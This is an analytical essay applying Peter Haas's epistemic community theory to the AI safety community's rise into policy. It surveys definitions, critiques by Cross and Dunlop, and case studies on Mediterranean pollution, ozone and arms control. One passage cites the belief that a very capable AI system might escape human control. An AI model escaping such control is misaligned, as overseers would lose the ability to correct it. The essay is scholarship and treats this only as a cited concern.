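# Epistemic community theory and the policy influence of AI safety

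## What an epistemic community is and why the idea is applied to AI safety

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the term its standard meaning in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He wanted to explain why governments facing problems they understood poorly, such as damage to the ozone layer, sometimes adopted policies that a small group of specialists had worked out. Researchers have since applied the idea in dozens of fields, and recently some have applied it to the people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

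Those people are an interesting case because their concern moved from the margins into government within a few years. Nathan and Hyams interviewed civil servants and others involved in governing new technologies about risks to all of humanity for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), and scepticism was one of the four main themes. Until quite recently, most academics also dismissed research on AI and human extinction as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in the news site Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Yet in October 2023 the British government published a paper saying there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, as City AM reported in *No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity*. The government's science office still thought such a threat "highly unlikely",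 but the government had put the question on the agenda of an international summit.

In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments to safety practices. AI safety ideas had reached policy, but their advocates were still some way from winning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That same month, administration officials were attacking effective altruism, the philosophical movement from which much of the concern about AI had come.

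Observers disagree about why the concern has spread this far. Some credit the argument itself. The campaign group ControlAI briefs politicians in person on extinction risk, and the method described in its account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, makes sense only if the argument can persuade people who owe the group nothing. Others credit the placement of people in policy jobs. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the influence to more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, whose salaries came from the funder Open Philanthropy. But fellows may not share their funder's ideas. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites a source close to the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows,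 as saying that they hold a wide range of views and that some doubt effective altruism. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that the spread of the AI safety community's members through technology companies, universities and policy organisations ensures their continued say in debates about AI.

Ideas, people and institutions are the three channels in dispute, and a single episode can involve all of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Later, according to the New Statesman (2026), he described AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution for government. He still had access to the top of government, but his message had changed. Events may also account for some of the influence. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will,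 not research* attributes "a brief window of attention" among policymakers to the AI model Fable 5.

The AI safety community here means the researchers, funders, advocates and officials who work to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It is small, with roughly 1,100 people working full time in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Some of its ideas come from philosophy, including Nick Bostrom's writing at Oxford in the early 2000s, and some from effective altruism, which holds that people should use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) recounts how that movement grew out of a charitable pledge that two Oxford philosophers launched in 2009, and how many of its adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.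 The community has no formal membership, and *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) compares belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, since its members are linked by shared concerns. The meaning of "AI safety" is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple view that the field covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and finds that view in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about it.

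### Haas's definition

In Haas's account, the members of an epistemic community are professionals whose recognised expertise in a domain gives them an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. A computer scientist who testifies to a legislature about how companies train AI models makes such a claim. Members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists; economists and engineers qualify if society values what they know. They must also share four things.

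Members of an epistemic community share principled beliefs, which are values that give them a reason to act. One example in AI safety is the belief that human extinction would be so great a loss, both to people alive now and to everyone who might have lived later, that even a modest chance of it justifies spending a career on reducing the risk. Someone could know everything about neural networks and still not be persuaded of this.

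Causal beliefs are claims about what produces the problem, and they come from the members' own analysis. They must also link possible policies to results. A typical causal belief in AI safety is that developers do not yet know how to make a very capable system reliably follow human instructions and values, so such a system might escape control, and governments could lower the danger by requiring tests before release or by slowing development. A person who accepts this diagnosis but doubts that the policies would work shares only part of the belief.

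Haas calls the third element shared notions of validity, which he defines as "intersubjective, internally defined criteria for weighing and validating knowledge". This means that members set their own common standards for deciding whether a claim is well supported. In AI safety, for example, many members give weight to numerical forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasting is one of the four practices that Ahmed and colleagues studied, alongside online forums and career advice, research papers, and prize competitions. Such standards can be informal, and at present much in the field depends on trust, reputation and the habit of sharing ideas on forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code that would require researchers to publish the materials behind their results.

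The last element is the policy enterprise, a set of common practices aimed at a set of problems to which members apply their professional skill. Haas adds that they do this "presumably out of the conviction that human welfare will be enhanced". Testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and advising governments on how to respond to the results would be an enterprise in this sense. The term refers to a continuing line of work, which is broader than support for a particular bill.

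The definition is demanding because a group must meet all of these conditions at once, which also separates epistemic communities from interest groups and social movements. In Haas's example, economists as a whole form a profession, while a subgroup such as the Keynesians could form an epistemic community if its members worked steadily on projects that followed from their shared views. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers in general would not count. The question is whether some subset of them would, together with the philosophers, lawyers and policy specialists who work alongside them.

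### Where the term came from

The idea is older than the definition and began in the study of science. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck described the "thought collective", a group of people with a common style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn, in the 1970 edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used "paradigm" in a broad sense for the beliefs, values and techniques that members of a scientific community share. Haas acknowledges that his concept somewhat resembles both. He connected it to policy by adding principled beliefs and a practical task outside the laboratory.

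John Ruggie introduced the phrase "epistemic communities" to the study of international politics in 1975. He took the word "episteme" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and used it for a dominant way of looking at social reality, with its shared symbols and mutual expectations. For Ruggie, an epistemic community consisted of the interrelated roles that grow up around such an outlook, so whole generations of diplomats might belong to one without having chosen to. Haas deliberately worked at what he called a lower level of abstraction, studying concrete and usually small groups of individuals. Researchers can list the members of such a group, read what they wrote and follow what they did.

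Other writers have defined epistemic communities differently. In 1979, Burkart Holzner and John Marx applied the term to people with a common faith in the scientific method. Peter Haas thought this too loose, because two people with that faith can still interpret ambiguous data in opposite ways. He also differed, more subtly, from his father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, who wrote in 1990 that members of epistemic communities submit their beliefs to reality tests outside the community. Ernst Haas hoped to show reason gradually gaining ground in collective decisions, which required experts and the wider policy world to share a basis for checking claims. Peter Haas doubted that such universal tests were possible and settled for tests internal to the community.

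This disagreement matters for AI safety. If internal tests suffice, a group that most academics consider fringe can still meet the third condition, so long as its members agree on what counts as support. If the tests must be external, other scientists' scepticism counts against the group from the start. The 1992 definition adopts the internal version, and Haas openly states that his approach is concerned with the political influence of a community's advice, not with whether the advice is correct. Calling the AI safety community an epistemic community therefore doesn't imply that its fears are right or wrong.

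The article that gave this definition opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, whose contributors applied the concept to subjects including nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and banking regulation. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted 638 publications that cited the article, across 54 disciplines, and found that few authors had identified a community by checking for all four shared beliefs. Most used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give policy advice.

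The literature on AI varies in the same way. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea early and reported Haas's conditions faithfully, but to a much wider group than AI safety. It included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, and one of his main cases was the movement against autonomous weapons. Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety specifically and define an epistemic community by "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production". This definition covers principled beliefs and, more or less, notions of validity, but it omits causal beliefs and the policy enterprise, even though the paper discusses the community's policy ambitions at length. Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, describes several epistemic communities that have competed over what AI is, which problems it causes and how to govern it. These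 uses are compatible, but a group that meets one of them does not necessarily meet Haas's conditions.

### Belonging and influence

Haas's definition of an epistemic community does not mention government posts, advisory roles or regular meetings with ministers. He discusses this kind of institutional access only when he explains how experts change policy, a process he describes in terms of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. He writes that a community can make its influence last to the extent that it builds up bureaucratic power in national administrations and international secretariats. This treats access as something that an existing community might fail to gain.

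Belfield also defines epistemic communities first and then asks when they persuade, using five factors from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. Communities are more likely to persuade when the issue is uncertain and prominent; when they have access to decision-makers and understand them; when their field offers respected numerical data and goals that fit existing institutions; when they get involved early, or while the matter is still technical; and when they are more credible and more united than their rivals. Access to decision-makers therefore helps a community persuade, but people don't need it to belong to one.

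The theory depends on keeping access to policymakers out of the definition. Two groups of experts might have the same training, beliefs and proposals, but ministers in one country appoint the first group to a new agency while ministers in another ignore the second. Both are epistemic communities under the 1992 definition, so comparing them shows that shared beliefs alone cannot explain the different outcomes. If the definition required access, the second group would not count, and neither would any other group that governments ignored. All the remaining communities would have access, and most would have had some effect. The claim that epistemic communities influence policy would then be true whatever the facts were, and nobody could learn anything by confirming it.

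Haas's advice on method requires a looser definition of an epistemic community, one that includes unsuccessful groups, so that researchers can compare successes with failures. He recommends first identifying the members and their beliefs, then tracing their influence by comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the periods before and after it became active. He also wants researchers to consider which other outcomes were credible and what else could explain the decision.

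Kalish's (2025) thesis *Existential Risk*, on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, concludes that the AI safety community had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence because its agenda conflicted with great-power competition. He may be wrong about the cause, but his conclusion would make no sense if influence were part of the definition of an epistemic community.

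Experts' access to policymakers can also mislead, since it is sometimes a result of policy. Haas grants that leaders occasionally consult experts to justify what they already meant to do, although he adds that these experts may end up imposing their own views. An investigator who took an advisory post as proof that an epistemic community existed, and then as evidence of its power, might mistake an effect of policy for its cause.

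Unity is one of two parts of the framework that are harder to divide this way. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of talks on space debris, explains Cross's view that a community's influence depends mainly on its internal cohesion, more than on its level of expertise. This is not quite the same circularity, even though shared beliefs are part of the definition, because members can share beliefs loosely or tightly. A loose community can meet the definition and still lose to a more cohesive rival. The argument works only if the researcher measures cohesion separately instead of inferring it from success.

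The other is recognition, which is harder. The definition requires recognised expertise, and Haas says that members' training, prestige and reputation give them their access to the political system. If an invitation from a prime minister counts as recognition, the definition again includes access. To avoid this, one can look for standing that experts had before officials consulted them, such as university posts, publications, or the regard of colleagues in neighbouring fields. That is fairly easy in atmospheric chemistry, but in AI safety, academic acceptance and political attention seem to have grown over much the same years, and each may have increased the other.

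## How expert networks are supposed to gain influence

In Haas's account, influence begins when officials face a decision they do not understand. They ask experts for advice, the experts' interpretation of the problem changes what the officials want, and some of the experts take up posts where they make that interpretation routine. Haas calls these steps uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. Later writers have mostly argued about how uncertain officials are and how much they let experts decide.

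### Uncertainty and shocks

Haas is concerned with uncertainty about how a physical or social process works, what else it affects, and what would follow if the government acted. He sets aside questions this kind of expert cannot settle, such as what a rival state intends, how likely a particular event is, or whether a country could reach a goal alone. A minister considering rules for advanced AI might not know how many chips a company owns, but she could find out by asking. She might also not know why a system trained on more chips would start to behave in new ways, or whether a test could catch this before release. More company records would not help her much there, because someone has to explain what they mean. Haas means this kind of explanation when he writes about advice, and he distinguishes it from guesses and raw data.

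Haas's formal definition of uncertainty, taken from the political scientist Alexander George, covers both missing information about the situation and missing general knowledge of what different actions would lead to. A government can often collect missing facts with its own staff, but when it has no model of cause and effect, outsiders who have one get to decide which facts matter.

Expert networks have the most room to gain influence when the harm lies in the future. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which favours rules that would reveal more evidence about AI risks, quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Officials cannot check such a prediction against events, so they must decide whether to trust the model. Haas adds, following the social theorist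 Jon Elster, that officials can usually list the possible outcomes but not assign probabilities to them. If experts do supply probabilities, officials may use them to justify waiting until someone else is responsible for the result.

Officials do not always notice that they have this problem, because organisations often apply old procedures to new problems. In the 1970s, for example, a Norwegian ministry gave offshore oil rigs the same safety rules it had given oil tankers. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or a failed policy to make officials look for help.

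A shock also makes officials easier to persuade. In ordinary times a politician can work out who her allies are and which position will keep them loyal, so she has reason to ignore advice that would alienate them. After a shock she may not know who her allies will be or what will keep her in office. Standing procedures may also fail, so she cannot repeat what the department did last time. She then has more reason to listen to someone who can explain what happened.

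Researchers disagree about how far leaders will listen to experts. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while scholars of political power expect them to accept only advice that serves goals they already had. Haas tries to accommodate both views by arguing that a self-interested leader may still follow experts when she cannot tell where her interest lies, and may go on delegating to them after a crisis has passed. He also notes that experts can cause such a crisis themselves, when news of a finding alarms both the public and officials. This makes the theory harder to test, since experts may have helped cause the crisis that gave them influence.

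Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, doubts that shocks matter so much. She regards uncertainty as the normal state of international affairs. Officials may call on experts more often after a crisis, but she sees no reason to assume that the advice is then more likely to succeed, and she suspects that a group must have built a reputation beforehand. Influence can also come without a crisis. In the late 1890s, scientists resolved their disagreement over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and governments could then adopt international sanitary rules for the first time. Haas and Cross may be describing different things, since a crisis could determine when officials ask for advice, while a group's earlier reputation could determine whether they ask that group.

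### Interpretation and political cover

Haas claims that experts can change what a government takes its interests to be, which goes beyond correcting mistakes about how to reach a goal. Experts may tell officials directly what the country stands to gain or lose, or they may point out a feature of the problem and let officials draw the conclusion. For example, a government that wants its AI companies to grow might regard safety testing as a cost to them. If advisers convince it that one serious accident would turn the public against the whole industry, it may start to regard testing as protection for the companies. The government still wants growth, but its policy has changed because its beliefs about cause and effect have changed.

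Experts can also shape a decision by narrowing the options. Officials rarely compare every possible policy, and the economist Herbert Simon argued that organisations tend to settle for one that is good enough. Advisers who explain why certain options would fail therefore influence the result, even though ministers still make the decision. Haas expects this influence to be greatest when a government is regulating something for the first time and its leaders have no strong views yet. The influence may then last, because officials tend to handle later questions in the same area the way they handled the first.

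Some leaders consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and perhaps to have someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. The experts then work out the details, predict where interests will clash and build support. This still gives them some power, because the leaders depend on them to defend the policy and to fix it when problems appear. That dependence may be how experts in this position sometimes impose their own views, as Haas says they can.

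Dunlop reports a case that fits this account in her research on hormone growth promoters. European Commission officials at first used their experts in a calculating way but later absorbed the experts' outlook. A single case cannot establish how common this is. Dunlop also warns that officials sometimes assemble the expert group themselves to support a decision they have already made.

### How much control officials keep

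Dunlop (2009) had earlier questioned, in *Policy Transfer as Learning*, whether officials usually lack as much knowledge as the theory implies. She argues that Haas's framework reflects an extreme case, the effort to control pollution in the Mediterranean, in which experts were able to shape both what governments knew and what they wanted. She calls this a "deficit model" of learning because the experts supply knowledge that officials lack. Officials can be unsure about technical matters and still have firm goals, and many have too much information rather than too little.

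She therefore separates control over the knowledge behind a policy from control over the goals that knowledge is meant to serve. This gives four kinds of learning, which she names with terms borrowed from research on adult education.

| Who controls the knowledge | Who sets the goals | Dunlop's term | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts | Formal learning | Officials adopt both the experts' account of the problem and their policy |
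| Experts | Officials | Non-formal learning | Officials rely on experts to support or carry out a policy they chose themselves |
| Officials | Experts | Informal learning | Officials gather their own evidence on how to meet a target that experts have set |
| Officials | Officials | Self-directed learning | Officials draw on many sources, and the experts are one voice among them or have none |

Haas's mechanism in its full form covers only the first row. A government that relied on AI safety researchers to test models, but used the results to reassure buyers of domestic AI products, would belong in the second row. The researchers would have much work and access but little say over the purpose of the testing.

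Dunlop applied the scheme to rbST, a genetically engineered hormone that makes cows give more milk. Scientists, vets, economists and lawyers associated with the manufacturer Monsanto and its university partners shared the four kinds of belief in Haas's definition, and they sought approval for the product in both the United States and the European Union. The US Food and Drug Administration already had its own goal of bringing rbST to market quickly, provided that the developers could show it was safe and effective. The experts supplied the knowledge, including an application of more than 55,000 pages.

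In 1984, officials in Europe pointed out that rbST, a product for raising milk yields, was a poor fit for a market that had just introduced milk quotas. The EU's scientific committee on veterinary medicines learned from the experts and concluded that rbST was safe, but decision-makers rejected its advice. They renewed a ban almost every year before extending it to 2000, and they used the experts' own trial data on udder infections to argue against rbST.

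The same community made its case in both places, so its beliefs and expertise cannot explain the different results. The officials' goals differed, and so did the rules about evidence, since European regulators weighed social and economic effects as well as safety. The American case is also weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because the regulator wanted to approve the product on roughly the terms the experts proposed and might well have done so with less persuasion.

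### Institutionalization

In the last step, members of the community turn successful advice into lasting influence by joining regulatory agencies and advisory committees, drafting background reports and briefing diplomats. Their assumptions become part of an agency's procedures, so colleagues who never met the original experts work from those assumptions too. Haas concludes from research on organisations that an established group will stay in place until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. He thinks international cooperation can continue in this way even after the states that first pressed for it have lost the power to compel others.

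Dunlop adds that officials who trust an established expert body may eventually adopt its ideas out of habit. She considers this most plausible for complex technical subjects with low or hidden political stakes. If she is right, officials who first turned to the experts because they were uncertain later follow them because they no longer feel uncertain.

New procedures do not always mean that officials have accepted the experts' ideas, however. *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas 1995) distinguishes learning from adaptation. Officials learn when they use expert knowledge to revise their beliefs about cause and effect and then change their policy. They adapt when they change their routines without revising those beliefs. The paper says that "learning is rare" in international organisations, most of which have merely adapted. A government could similarly create an AI testing office because other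 governments had one, or because voters were worried, without accepting any of AI safety researchers' reasons for thinking the systems are dangerous. An investigator would have to examine officials' reasons for creating the office, preferably those they gave in private, as well as the office itself.

Haas and Haas also argue that competing groups of experts try to take over the relevant bureaucracies, and that the winners then need the support of a coalition of dominant states, because a majority of weak states is not enough. International organisations rarely go on to gain the authority to make governments act on the new knowledge. Haas and Haas suggest that this may be because experts seldom continue to agree once they no longer control their knowledge.

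### The conditions for success

Since the mechanism can fail at any step, researchers have tried to list the circumstances in which it works. Cross condensed an earlier survey by the political scientist Anthony Zito into a table of twelve circumstances that make a community more likely to persuade, grouped under five headings that Belfield restates as factors. Officials have more reason to consult experts when an issue is uncertain and salient, especially if they are unhappy with past policy. Access lets experts give their advice, and it helps if they can anticipate what other participants will want.

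Cross uses "policy field coherence" to mean that respected numerical data are available, that goals fit existing institutions, and that the subject concerns nature more than society. When goals fit, officials can act on the advice without much disruption. Timing matters because experts can set the terms of a debate more easily than they can change a decision that is nearly made. They can also influence a technocratic phase, in which specialists settle details, more easily than broad political beliefs. The last heading, coalition building, covers the members' professional standing and any disunity among their rivals.

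Cross applies the term "scope conditions" only to the items about uncertainty, and Belfield follows her. The other items describe what helps or hinders a network within that scope. The theory does not apply outside its scope conditions, whereas lacking one of the other advantages only lowers a network's chance of success.

Cross puts most weight on the community's internal cohesion. She proposes measuring it by how competitively members are selected and how thoroughly they train, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A group need not score highly on all four. Her examples come mainly from the European Union. When governments there give senior military officials rigid instructions, the officials sometimes stay away from a meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out, to avoid breaking the group's consensus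 themselves. This is good evidence that cohesion can change how members behave. She also hypothesizes that more cohesive groups have more influence, and leaves this for others to test by comparing communities.

Cross also wants researchers to look beyond scientists. Haas never limited the concept to them, but most later studies did. Cross argues that diplomats, judges, generals and clergy can have expertise that society recognises, and she cites Nukhet Sandal's research on Protestant leaders who helped to end apartheid in South Africa. She thinks professionalism holds such groups together and their authority depends more on social recognition than on proof. She would exclude "Free Tibet" activists because moral conviction, not professional expertise, motivates them. This wider concept can more easily include AI safety's philosophers and policy specialists, but it is hard to reconcile with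 the items in her own table that favour numerical data and natural systems.

### Which conditions are necessary

None of these writers lists the conditions that must all hold for experts to gain influence in the way Haas describes, but the mechanism implies three. There must be a group with a common account of the problem, officials who want advice on it, and some contact between them. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) comes closest to stating the second, since it treats officials' demand for expert input as an extension of the original condition of uncertainty. Officials may want advice to solve an urgent problem, to gain legitimacy or to support a position they already hold. Numerical data, early timing and weak rivals improve the odds but are not required.

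The role of some other conditions is less clear. Cross lists uncertainty among the scope conditions but also argues that very influential communities can affect policy even when an issue seems quite certain, so for her it cannot be necessary. Haas is unclear about whether experts gain influence before or after they take government posts. In places he presents posts as a way of making influence last, which suggests that experts persuade first. But he also writes that the use of expert knowledge in policy depends on the experts' ability to gain bureaucratic power, and that their entry into governing institutions prepares the way for wider acceptance of their beliefs, which would mean that they need posts before their ideas can spread.

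Political salience seems to both help and hinder expert influence. Cross's table lists it as a favourable circumstance, since officials have more reason to seek advice on a subject that voters care about. But the table also favours technocratic phases, and Haas cites research finding that informal links between officials of different governments weakened as their subjects became politically prominent. It is plausible that some attention helps experts to be heard, while a lot of attention brings in parties, companies and voters who compete with them, but nobody in this literature says where the turning point lies.

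### Whether the list fits any outcome

A sceptic can fairly complain that such a list can explain any outcome. Almost every real case has some of the twelve circumstances and lacks others, and the table doesn't weight them. A researcher can therefore credit the experts' success to their access or the uncertainty of the issue, and blame their failure on rivals or bad timing. The items can also be reinterpreted to fit a case. Cross's table lists natural systems, as opposed to social ones, but Belfield changes this to technical systems, which allows AI to count as a favourable subject. The change may be reasonable, but it is easy to make when one already has a case in mind.

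The theory is also loose about what counts as influence. Dunlop argues that international policy coordination is the most that experts can achieve and therefore the wrong standard for judging them, and she would look instead at what officials have learned. She has a point, since experts can prevail without producing any agreement. Haas notes that in negotiations over commodity trade, experts were coming to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort to coordinate collapsed. But researchers who can count either a new policy or a change of mind as success will find success more often.

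Health technology assessment, the subject Löblová studies, illustrates the difficulty. Its practitioners weigh the medical, economic and ethical evidence on treatments, often to help governments decide what public health systems should pay for. In Poland they trained ministry officials, gained influence inside the ministry and convinced the minister. Czech experts with the same aim failed, and for decades the EU had no official body for such assessments. Löblová offers four possible reasons for the EU's slow progress. The experts may never have won over key member states; opponents or rival ideas may have beaten them; the community may have lacked cohesion or faced too sensitive a subject; or officials may have felt no need for advice. All four are compatible with what happened, and she leaves the choice between them to further research.

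Defenders of the theory can reply that these explanations would leave different evidence. If officials felt no need for advice, their papers should contain few requests for it. If rivals won, there should be a record of their arguments and meetings. Each item on the list also implies a difference between similar communities. For example, the one with better access should succeed more often. Researchers can test this if they score the cases before they know the results and compare cases that differ in only a few respects.

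With this reply, the list still works as a set of hypotheses, but not as an explanation applied after the event. Belfield used it both ways in 2020, first to explain the AI community's past successes and then to judge its prospects. Suitable pairs of cases are also hard to find. In the rbST case, the United States and the EU differed in their farm policies, rules of evidence and networks of biotechnology experts all at once. Dunlop's comparison can rule out the experts' beliefs as the source of the different outcomes, but it cannot determine which of the other factors mattered most.

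## What the founding case studies showed

Comparable cases were already scarce when the theory began, and the evidence of the time was against Haas. Research on American regulation had found that scientists had at most a slight and brief influence, and research on international cooperation had found that governments were no more willing to give up control over technical subjects than over security. The case studies that Haas and his colleagues published between 1989 and 1992 therefore had to show that experts could sometimes have much more influence, and that nothing else explained the result.

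### Pollution in the Mediterranean

In 1975 most of the countries around the Mediterranean, including several that had recently fought each other, adopted a joint plan against pollution of the sea. The UN Environment Programme organised it, and treaties on dumping, oil spills and waste from the land followed. Poorer countries had been wary, and Algeria's government had regarded pollution control as a luxury that would slow its industry. By the 1980s Algeria and Egypt both supported the plan. *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) was Haas's attempt to explain this change.

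Peter Haas traced the Mediterranean Action Plan to a network of ecologists and marine scientists. The UN Environment Programme gave laboratories around the sea equipment, training and money to monitor pollution, which raised the standing of their scientists. Some of them then joined or advised new environmental agencies, where they pressed for national laws and wider treaties. Haas compared countries and found that governments which gave ecologists responsibility for environmental policy supported the plan more strongly and did more to carry it out at home than governments which did not.

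France had the region's most advanced marine science and paid for much of the work, so the plan might have followed French wishes. Haas answered this rival explanation by arguing that the treaties covered more kinds of pollution than France had wanted, and that cooperation deepened while France's lead over its neighbours was shrinking.

This is the cleanest comparison among the founding cases. The countries shared the same sea, treaties and network, and their scientists held roughly the same beliefs, but they differed in whether members of the network held government posts. However, a government that staffs a new environmental agency with ecologists may already have decided to take pollution more seriously. Haas also had no country with an equally strong agency run by people who did not think like ecologists, so he could not say whether the posts would have had the same effect without the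 beliefs.

Haas mentions that several groups of natural scientists joined the ecologists' coalition but accepted only part of their outlook. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, add that the ecologists had designed a programme rich enough for other groups to benefit from supporting it. A laboratory director who wanted new instruments had reason to praise the plan whatever he thought about ecology. The case is therefore good evidence that experts in office can change a government's policy, but weaker evidence about how much their ideas contributed.

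### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that the chlorine in CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. James Lovelock, whose instrument had first detected the gases in the air, had assumed they were harmless. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them.

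For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas conducted more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and read files from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. He identified a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers who collected evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. He thought the community's greatest achievement was influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two changed their positions, every other government and company had to reconsider its own.

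Haas also compared countries in the ozone case. In the United States, members of the community worked in or close to the agencies that made ozone policy. Britain's government was much more resistant, and it could block a common position in the European Community, which decided by consensus. The past, present and future holders of the Community's rotating chair drafted its first positions. Britain happened to rotate off this drafting committee, which could then support stricter controls. Britain changed its position after its scientific review group reported in 1987 and 1988, and by March 1989 the Community's twelve members had agreed to a ban.

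The design varied experts' access across countries while holding the scientific literature roughly constant, since everyone could read the same papers. But company interests also varied. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American producers had already lost that market and stood to gain if foreign competitors lost it too. Maxwell (1997), in a study of DuPont's policies, writes that CFCs cost so much to ship relative to their price that companies made them near their largest markets. Replacing a cheap bulk chemical with new compounds that few rivals could make was attractive to DuPont, provided that regulation forced customers to switch.

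Defenders of Haas can point to the timing of DuPont's decisions. The company slowed its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It supported international limits in 1986, after a large scientific assessment, and announced that it would stop making CFCs in March 1988, within days of a report that ozone over populated regions had fallen. The evidence seems to have determined when DuPont acted, and the company's commercial position made acting cheap. The same evidence might have had far less effect on a company with no substitute to sell.

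The community's membership raises a further difficulty. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas described it, includes Molina, Rowland and other researchers, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Benedick was the chief American negotiator of the treaty, and if he already belonged to the community, it did not need to persuade him. Haas could reply that Benedick was a diplomat whom the scientists won over, as his theory would predict. If they won him over after he took charge of the negotiations in 1985, that is evidence of their influence, but if he already agreed with them, whoever appointed him deserves much of the credit. Benedick (2005) was in a position to know how much the scientists mattered, but he was also describing his own success when he later told a Senate committee that the ozone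 story shows how critical scientists can be to policy under uncertainty.

### Litfin's rereading of the ozone case

In *Ozone discourses*, the political scientist Karen Litfin (1994) attributes much of the result of the same negotiations to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who put research into terms that officials could use. She does not deny that a small group without money or votes persuaded most of the world's governments, but she disputes that scientific consensus persuaded them. India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, summarizes her view that framing and interpretation were central and that Haas's approach only partly explains how the policy came about.

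Ozone science in the mid-1980s could be framed in very different ways. Chemists knew of about 240 reactions in the upper atmosphere, and most computer models used 150 or fewer of them to project ozone levels a century ahead. The projections also depended heavily on an economic question, how fast CFC use would grow. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a scenario with 2.5 percent annual growth produced health effects 90 percent greater than one with 1.2 percent. Officials who preferred to wait could assume slow growth and cite the same models as officials who wanted to act.

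American brokers got around this by asking how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere instead of how much ozone would disappear by a given year. CFCs last for many decades, so even steady emissions would keep raising chlorine levels, and only deep cuts would stop the rise. This argument did not need an exact forecast of ozone loss. It also brought a timescale of generations into politicians' short-term decisions, an effect Litfin emphasises. The Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported in 1985, also made caution seem more reasonable, although negotiators formally set it aside because nobody had yet established its cause.

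Later writers agree with her about the state of the evidence. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the ozone treaties as precautionary agreements that governments reached before the proof was conclusive. In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke criticizes an American judges' guide for teaching that a consensus beyond doubt drove the policy. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans supports his view, since it came nearly a decade before the Montreal agreement.

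These points weaken the popular version of the story more than they weaken Haas's account. His definition requires members of the community to agree, even if the rest of the profession does not. Members may also share the principled belief that the danger of waiting is unacceptable, which needs no proof. His account of influence already includes a step called interpretation, which looks much like framing. Haas and Litfin still disagree about the order of events. In Haas's account, experts first come to share beliefs and then carry them to governments, whereas Litfin argues that knowledge and power affect each other throughout, so political pressure also affects what experts come to treat as the important fact. Her position resembles the claim in science and technology studies (STS) that knowledge and political order are made together.

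Litfin has the stronger argument about the choice of chlorine as the measure. All sides had access to the underlying chemistry, and it had not persuaded the Europeans. But she cannot show that the new framing would have worked without people such as Benedick to bring it into the talks, because the framing and the people came from the same group.

### Arms control experts and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

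In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive argument that such defences would make both sides less safe, because if one country could protect its cities, its rival would fear a first strike and build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this argument from an American community of strategists and scientists into American policy, then to the Soviet Union and finally into the treaty.

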